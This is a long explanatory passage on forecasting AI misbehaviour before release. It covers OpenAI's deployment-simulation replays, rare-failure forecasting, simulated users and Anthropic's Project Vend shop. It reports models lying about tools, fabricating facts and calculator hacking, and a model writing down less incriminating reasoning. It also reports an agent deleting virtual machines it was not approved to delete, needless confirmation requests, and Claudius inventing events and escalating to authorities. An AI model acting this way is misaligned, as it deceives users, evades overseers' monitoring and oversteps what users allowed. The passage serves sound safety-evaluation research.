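The rules leave room for judgement. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that explains the credibility frameworks without adding obligations. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

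### Testing on people who have not agreed to it

The case for staged deployment follows from Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic. If no developer can prove beforehand that a car is safe enough, the remaining evidence has to come from use, and it is better to collect it with a few cars in easy conditions than with thousands everywhere. Waiting also has a downside. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith reminded the Senate in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026) that about 100 Americans die in traffic every day. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

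The objection is that this makes the public part of an experiment. Unlike a passenger, a child getting off a school bus has not chosen to be near a driverless car. Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop operating for about eight hours on school days until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes its reply that the cars had improved materially since the update and had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that Waymo put its operations ahead of safety by continuing to drive while the violations went on.

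Waymo's reply has some merit. By its own figures for Austin, every million miles driven by average human drivers instead of its cars would lead to two or three more injury crashes, so a complete halt during school hours might have increased total injuries. But that argument is about the average risk to everyone, and the district was worried about a known fault that endangered children in particular. The argument is also weaker against a narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off streets with bus stops when the buses are running, because that would have moved far fewer miles to human drivers.

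Waymo has accepted restrictions of that kind for other faults. In 2026 it recalled software that could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, and NHTSA recorded that the company had tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy. It also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. Staged deployment is easiest to defend when the developer is willing to return to an earlier stage. Driving past school buses could be justified as a way to discover an unknown fault, but not after Waymo's engineers had identified the fault.

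## Forecasting a chatbot's failure rates by replaying real conversations

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests new language models on records of past conversations, much as Waymo tests new driving software on recordings of past drives. The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, predicts a failure rate, such as 198 lies about tools per 100,000 replies. The company can check the prediction within weeks of release because ChatGPT has so many users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and reports how accurate its forecasts were.

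### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have another language model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. Freeze the grading instructions and record the rates as the forecast.
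5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions and compare the rates.

Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears about as often as it did in recent use, so nobody has to sort the requests into kinds and estimate weights, as the customer with the two delivery robots did. The model also has few clues that it is being tested, because real users wrote the messages.

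The replay stops after one reply because the user's next recorded message responds to what the old model said, and might make no sense after a different reply. Waymo has the same problem with recorded cyclists. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The replay may miss misbehaviour that develops over a long conversation with the new model, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies.

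The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with its predecessors GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The researchers made 60 forecasts, one for each kind of misbehaviour in each model after GPT-5. They made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the results were known.

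### Whether misbehaviour would rise or fall

OpenAI's usual safety tests use hard prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with deployment simulation by using each to predict whether nine kinds of disallowed content, all covered by both methods, would become more or less common in the next model. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

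Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were about extremism. No model had ever failed those prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Being unable to detect a change because every model passes is a real weakness, but it is different from predicting a change in the wrong direction. Without extremism, the counts are 9 and 7 out of 10. With the smaller changes included, they are 20 and 16 out of 27.

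### Forecasts against the assumption of no change

Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that gives higher rates to the more common kinds of misbehaviour will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for assuming that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

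The table shows six of the 20 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

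The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the old rate. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but it rose.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered a test of whether their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change, meaning that they filed the hypothesis and the scoring rule in advance. If K of N graded replies misbehave and the forecast rate is p, the score is:

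−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the real count was less surprising under the forecast. Averaged over the 20 behaviours, deployment simulation scored slightly worse than assuming no change. The p-value was 0.66, so the test did not support the hypothesis.

This score gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. Underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 worsened the score about 40 times as much as underestimating extremism by a factor of 3.5. The result therefore depends mainly on deployment simulation's large gain on lying about tools and its large losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Deployment simulation would have had the better score without those two losses, but a forecaster cannot exclude the worst errors after seeing the results.

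Williams and colleagues point out that deployment simulation did better when rates changed substantially, which is when forecasts matter more. It beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Some of this difference is inevitable, because assuming no change works well when rates change little. A developer also doesn't know before release which behaviours' rates will change substantially.

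The researchers also finalised the scored forecasts after GPT-5.4's release. They had filed a first set on 6 March 2026, but they improved the simulation after the release and filed a second set on 20 April. They did not look at the real results until the next day, so they made the second set without knowing the outcome. They then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. Their corrections raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

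A second preregistered test compared the rate forecasts with estimates from the hard prompts. The p-value was 0.13 with the original March forecasts. The corrected result favoured deployment simulation (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. A user may think a figure came from a source when the model only calculated it. This is a form of reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

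The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the earlier rate of 11.0 would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of only 3.2. Anyone who relied on the simulation would have expected the problem to shrink by about 85%, but it became about three times as common.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. When the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search picked out the behaviour, which was new in that model. But they ran the search after the behaviour was known, and it was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so the search might still miss a rarer or subtler problem.

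For GPT-5.4, the researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 real conversations, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found nothing new. The prediction assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times, which has been tested only for calculator hacking.

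### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can fail because users have different conversations with the new model (distribution shift), or because the replay does not reproduce how the model behaves in ChatGPT (low fidelity). Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after users had started talking to it.

Suppose a behaviour really occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies. Replaying the new model on its own conversations gives a rate of 15, and replaying it on the old model's conversations gives 20. The first replay used the right conversations, so its error, a factor of 2, comes from low fidelity. Using the old conversations raises the rate from 15 to 20, which is an error of a factor of 1.33. The two errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the forecast of 20 is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

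For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the replay's low fidelity. With a perfectly faithful replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the low fidelity arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tool use is harder to reproduce, because a web search may return different results a month later.

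This is encouraging for OpenAI, which can improve its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But the old conversations came from a closely related model only a few months older, and they might cause much more of the error after a bigger change.

For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's release than it changed between one model and the next. OpenAI updated its models' standing instructions during those periods, so either the updates or users could have caused the variation. Still, the variation suggests that a forecast should use the most recent conversations available instead of a sample from several months.

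### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI was already using the method when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, called the method experimental and acknowledged "significant biases". To protect users' privacy, software removes identifying details from conversations before the replay. OpenAI suspected that this caused one of the biases, by leading the grader to report fabricated facts where there are none.

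OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reduces the effect of such biases by comparing one replay with another. The harassment figures from the earlier study show why this can help. The replay of GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0, about 1.5 times as high. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5. Multiplying it by the same factor gives 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. The adjustment works only if the bias is about the same for both models. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content, it would have reduced the average error only from about 1.5 to 1.4.

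OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer disallowed replies on mental health. Before release, it also checked how accurate the replay was by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

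The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. This result is less reassuring because an earlier version of the simulation missed most of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

OpenAI did not carry out the fifth step, checking the forecast, for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation so much since making those forecasts that it thought it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. If every improvement to the method makes the last forecast impossible to check, nobody can tell whether the forecasts are getting better. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping the old grading instructions and using them once more after release.

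### Simulated tool results for coding agents

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chatbot. It may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services, and each result affects what it does next. The files and services will have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

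OpenAI therefore has another language model make up the result of each tool call. To keep the results realistic, it gives this simulator:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated call can return the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations
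- read-only access to network services

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge, also a language model, the real and simulated endings of the same task in random order and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all the aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

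A judge's failure to tell simulated deployment from real deployment doesn't prove that the agent misbehaves equally often in both. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have missed some of the same differences. A more direct check replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks and compared its misbehaviour rates with the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the gap between them was just within the margin of error.

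Realistic errors are an important part of the simulation. In the comments on a forum post also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked which situations make a model mention being tested, and whether these also matter most for safety. If so, a low average rate of such mentions would be a poor guide to the cases of most concern. The reply gave tool errors and unexpected file changes as examples. Williams and colleagues write that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misaligned behaviour. A simulator whose tools always worked would therefore leave out some of the situations in which an agent is most likely to misbehave.

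OpenAI has since used simulated tools to forecast severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. In one real case, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

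The next forecast, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), was for an improvement. In a replay of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53% (95% interval about 30% to 69%, if the flags were independent). The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons, so this simulation was somewhat easier to recognise than the one in the original study. Astra also mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

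### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. The chats date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of the three newer models. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would misbehave less.

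*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested forecasts made by replaying public chats, which were old and simple. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Yet replaying them with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. In a comparison of five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but usually not to tell whether a new model is slightly worse than the last.

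Replaying WildChat conversations was much less accurate at predicting six behaviours involving longer tasks and tools, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. By one measure, the errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure probably reflects a few behaviours that almost never occurred in the WildChat replays, because the average error over all misaligned behaviours was only 3.6.

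Outside researchers usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most, probably because it is hard to detect without seeing the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents difficult scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these models closely matched, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This could mean that everyday conversations reveal something about serious risks, but Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, also account for much of the Petri score. They also wondered whether the judge favoured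 OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and might share that preference.

### Missing conversations and changing users

Old conversations contain only what people asked the old model to do. If a new model can control a web browser for the first time, no recorded conversation will include a request to do so. Users also learn what a model is good at and begin to give it longer or riskier tasks. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. All three forecasts were for successive versions in one series.

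The sample also leaves out a good deal of current use, including business accounts, conversations with attached files, software that other companies have built on OpenAI's models, and people who do not let OpenAI use their data. It omits Temporary Chats as well, which ChatGPT does not save in the user's history. People may prefer these for requests they would rather not have on record, in which case some kinds of misbehaviour could be more common there. The check after release used the same exclusions, so even a perfect match between forecast and outcome would not show whether the forecasts hold for the excluded uses.

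The forecasts cover what the model writes before OpenAI's other safeguards act on it. Separate filters block some disallowed replies, so users should see fewer of them than forecast.

### Graders that depend on the model's reasoning

The check after release will not reveal a grader error that affects the replay and real use equally. If the grader detects only half of a model's lies in both settings, both measured rates will be half the true rates, and the forecast will still look accurate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but even validated graders make mistakes.

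The problem is worse for behaviours that are identified by what the model was thinking. In this study, a false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that it is false. If the next model does not write such thoughts down, the measured rate will fall even if the model misleads users as often as before.

There are signs that this is starting to happen. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote. Some of the 53% fall in severe flags could therefore have occurred because misbehaviour was harder to detect. That probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are recognisable without the reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, is harder to distinguish from an honest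 mistake.

### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets one safe reply might still get a harmful one 0.1% of the time, which testers would need thousands of replies to detect. Jones and colleagues call this rate the prompt's elicitation probability. It is very low for most prompts, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts where it is highest.

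The researchers found that these highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. For example, a tester might have tried 1,000 prompts and want to know what would happen with 100,000.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | −3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | −1.33 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% | −0.89 |

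Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 multiplies the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability of a harmful answer by two-thirds, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in eight attempts, compared with once in a hundred for the worst prompt in the test.

In practice, Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score:

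ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Here p is the prompt's elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should rise along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Many weak prompts can be as dangerous as one strong one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities for all the prompts that users will send, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

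1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

With 10,000 prompts that each have a chance of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method, mainly on versions of Claude, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% over a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

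A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for a behaviour that the test never produced, though it would be poor for a common one. But the experiments never compared a forecast with real use, because a language model wrote all the prompts and the "deployment" was a larger batch of them. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that was quicker than sampling whole replies. Only ten prompts determine the line, so the result can also depend heavily on luck.

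The method also assumes that future prompts will come from the same mix as the tested ones. People who want harmful instructions will change their approach when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not study that. Their method can estimate how bad the worst of many similar prompts will be, but not the effect of a trick that nobody in the sample has tried.

Estimating the probability of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies takes tens of thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. This gave about the same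 estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers have published those workings.

Angell and colleagues also showed that checking one reply per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, without trying to get around its safety training. The model's most likely reply was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but when they asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Even rewording a request without trying to deceive the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

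## Simulated users compared with real people

OpenAI's replays of real conversations stop after one reply. To test an agent over a whole conversation, someone has to play the user. Paying people to do this is slow and expensive, so developers often use a user simulator, which is a language model told to act as a particular person, such as a customer who wants to return some shoes. Other tests leave the user out and give the model all the facts at once.

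### Medical advice with and without a person

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025; published in Nature Medicine in February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared what language models know about medicine with the help people get from them. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios, and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as calling a doctor. They randomly assigned each participant one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of the participant's own choice, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026).

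The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the results.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 95% | Under 35% |
| Chose the right action | Over 56% | About 44% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than those who relied on more traditional methods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

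Testing the models alone overstated the success rate of people using them by a factor of at least 2.7 for identifying conditions, compared with about 1.3 for choosing actions. The error for conditions looks larger when measured by failures, because the models alone missed 5% of the conditions and people using them missed over 65%, at least 13 times as many. The action usually matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, and the models often chose the wrong action even when they had all the facts.

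According to a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), participants often didn't know what information to give the model, and the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations. Some participants misunderstood or ignored the advice. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026).

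Moderate losses at each stage can combine into a large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of people describe their symptoms well enough, that the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and that half of the people who see the right answer pick it out. The overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 33%. A model with excellent knowledge could therefore produce a result like the one in the table.

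An expert quoted in heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison "somewhat misleading", because people experienced with language models had probably written the queries used to test the models alone. This is a reasonable objection to treating the two columns as a direct comparison of models with people. But it also explains why the 95% was a poor forecast, since most patients don't have that experience. Another expert, Kerstin Denecke, told heise that a medical chatbot should take a structured history, as a doctor does. A test that supplies every symptom at the start cannot show whether a model can do this well.

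The participants were not ill, so the experiment was itself a test environment. A real patient can check a symptom that the scenario doesn't mention and has more reason to read the advice carefully, but may also be frightened or confused. The success rate among real patients could therefore be higher or lower.

All three models are now old. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study that found newer models, including GPT-5, did not automatically give better advice about whether to seek care. None of the study's 13 cases suitable for self-treatment was answered correctly by every model on every run, and most of the models never recommended self-treatment. But the study had no human users, and a search found no repeat of Bean and colleagues' experiment with newer models, so these results do not show whether the gap has narrowed.

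### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated conversations had failed to predict the problems, just as exam-style benchmarks had. One likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its instructions and describes it clearly.

*VeriSim* (2026) tests medical models with simulated patients who communicate less clearly. One model's diagnostic accuracy fell from 78.4% to 62.8%, and a smaller model's from 64.2% to 41.8%. Bean and colleagues also found a drop in how often conditions were identified correctly, and theirs was much larger. The models and scenarios were different, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. *VeriSim* reproduces only part of the problem, because the model makes the final diagnosis and no person has to pick the right advice out of its reply.

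Simulated patients can also be realistic in one way and unrealistic in another. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared them with people trained to play patients for medical students. The simulated patients conveyed much the same clinical content but differed in conversational style and emotional expression. GPT-4o was among the closest to people in answer length, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was closer in how often it repeated words. These comparisons used one set of conversations about respiratory illness, and nobody has checked whether the measures match what clinicians consider realistic.

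### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs tested whether language models could run a simple business for months. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email, sets prices and tells a second agent when to restock. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the value of cash and unsold stock at the end.

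| | Average final value | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Each model had five runs, but the person had one five-hour attempt. Claude's average was more than four times its starting money, although it made a profit in only three of its five runs.

The simulation's main finding was that models lost track of the business over long runs. In Claude's shortest run, it tried to restock the machine with goods that had not arrived, wrongly concluded that it had failed and declared the business closed. When the daily fee was still charged, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up.

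Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, but a formula determines how much customers buy, so customers cannot do things like ask for a discount. For each product, the simulator sets a usual price, a usual number of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. For example, if a drink with an elasticity of −1.5 usually sells 10 cans a day at $2.00, raising the price by 20% to $2.40 cuts sales by 30% to 7 cans. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weather, the day of the week, the season and the variety of goods, and adds some random variation.

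### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. They also played the wholesaler without telling the model, so the real shop was partly simulated.

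The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful items, but customers easily talked it into bad deals. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others began ordering metal objects. Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost and sold many of them at a loss, which caused the shop's steepest fall in value. It also gave a cube away. Employees persuaded it to issue discount codes, and it offered Anthropic staff 25% off although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would end the codes but offered them again within days.

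Claudius also made mistakes that no customer had talked it into. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then wrote that it had signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused it.

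Vending-Bench partly predicted how Claudius would behave in Anthropic's real shop. In both settings, a Claude model acted on events that had not happened and then appealed to outside authorities. But Vending-Bench could not have predicted the losses on metal cubes, because it calculated demand with a formula and its customers could not make requests or bargain. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in to real customers so readily because it was trained to be helpful.

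The two results do not measure the simulator's error, because the models were different versions of Claude and one unprofitable month is compatible with a simulation in which two of five runs made no profit. Someone who relied on the simulated average of $2,218 would still have been badly misled about how the shop would do.

### The second phase

Anthropic later moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and opened others in New York and London. Its second report on *Project Vend* (2025) says that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared over time. Claudius now had software to track customers and could always see what it had paid for its stock. One of the most effective changes was making it check costs and delivery times before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits.

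Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". The manager had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius, which is unsurprising because both used the same model.

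Customers kept finding new weaknesses in the agents. The agents were ready to agree on a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius then announced that a human employee, Mihir, had been elected chief executive.

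The improvement in profits is hard to attribute to the agents alone, because the customers changed too. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The later shop therefore had an easier mix of customers, and this distribution shift made the agents look better. Anthropic responded by letting reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to exploit both versions of the set-up, and they too found ways to get free goods.

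Simulated businesses have become more complicated. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages a network of vending machines and pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five models tested did worse than a simple set of rules for managing stock. Comparing models with such rules shows whether they outperform ordinary software, which Vending-Bench's comparison with a single human player could not show.

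### Simulated customers who are too easy to serve

A language model, rather than a formula, could play the shop's customers, but it might be a poor substitute for Anthropic's staff. The best evidence comes from τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles requests from a language model playing a customer of an airline or an online shop. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

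Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2, the agent throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient one. The agent therefore failed 22.2% of tasks with that simulator and 36.4% with people, so the simulator understated the failure rate by a factor of 1.6.

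Simulated customers played by GPT-4o were wordier and more polite than real people, and gave more details at the start.

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Trying a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

A real customer might write only that they need help with a return, so the agent has to ask for the order number, whereas a simulator often gives the name, email address and order number in one message. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to suggest an alternative. Zhou, Sun and colleagues identified these features by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate.

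More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or characters produced lower success rates than real people did, but probably because they were bad at following the task. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but its average error in predicting success across levels of difficulty rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. That trial covered only 50 tasks and one prompt, so a different prompt might work better.

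The program that decides whether an agent has succeeded is another source of error. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that the program marked as successes. A simulator could therefore reproduce the program's success rate exactly and still predict customer satisfaction poorly.

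### Errors that cancel in the average

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the model that simulates the user could change an agent's score. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

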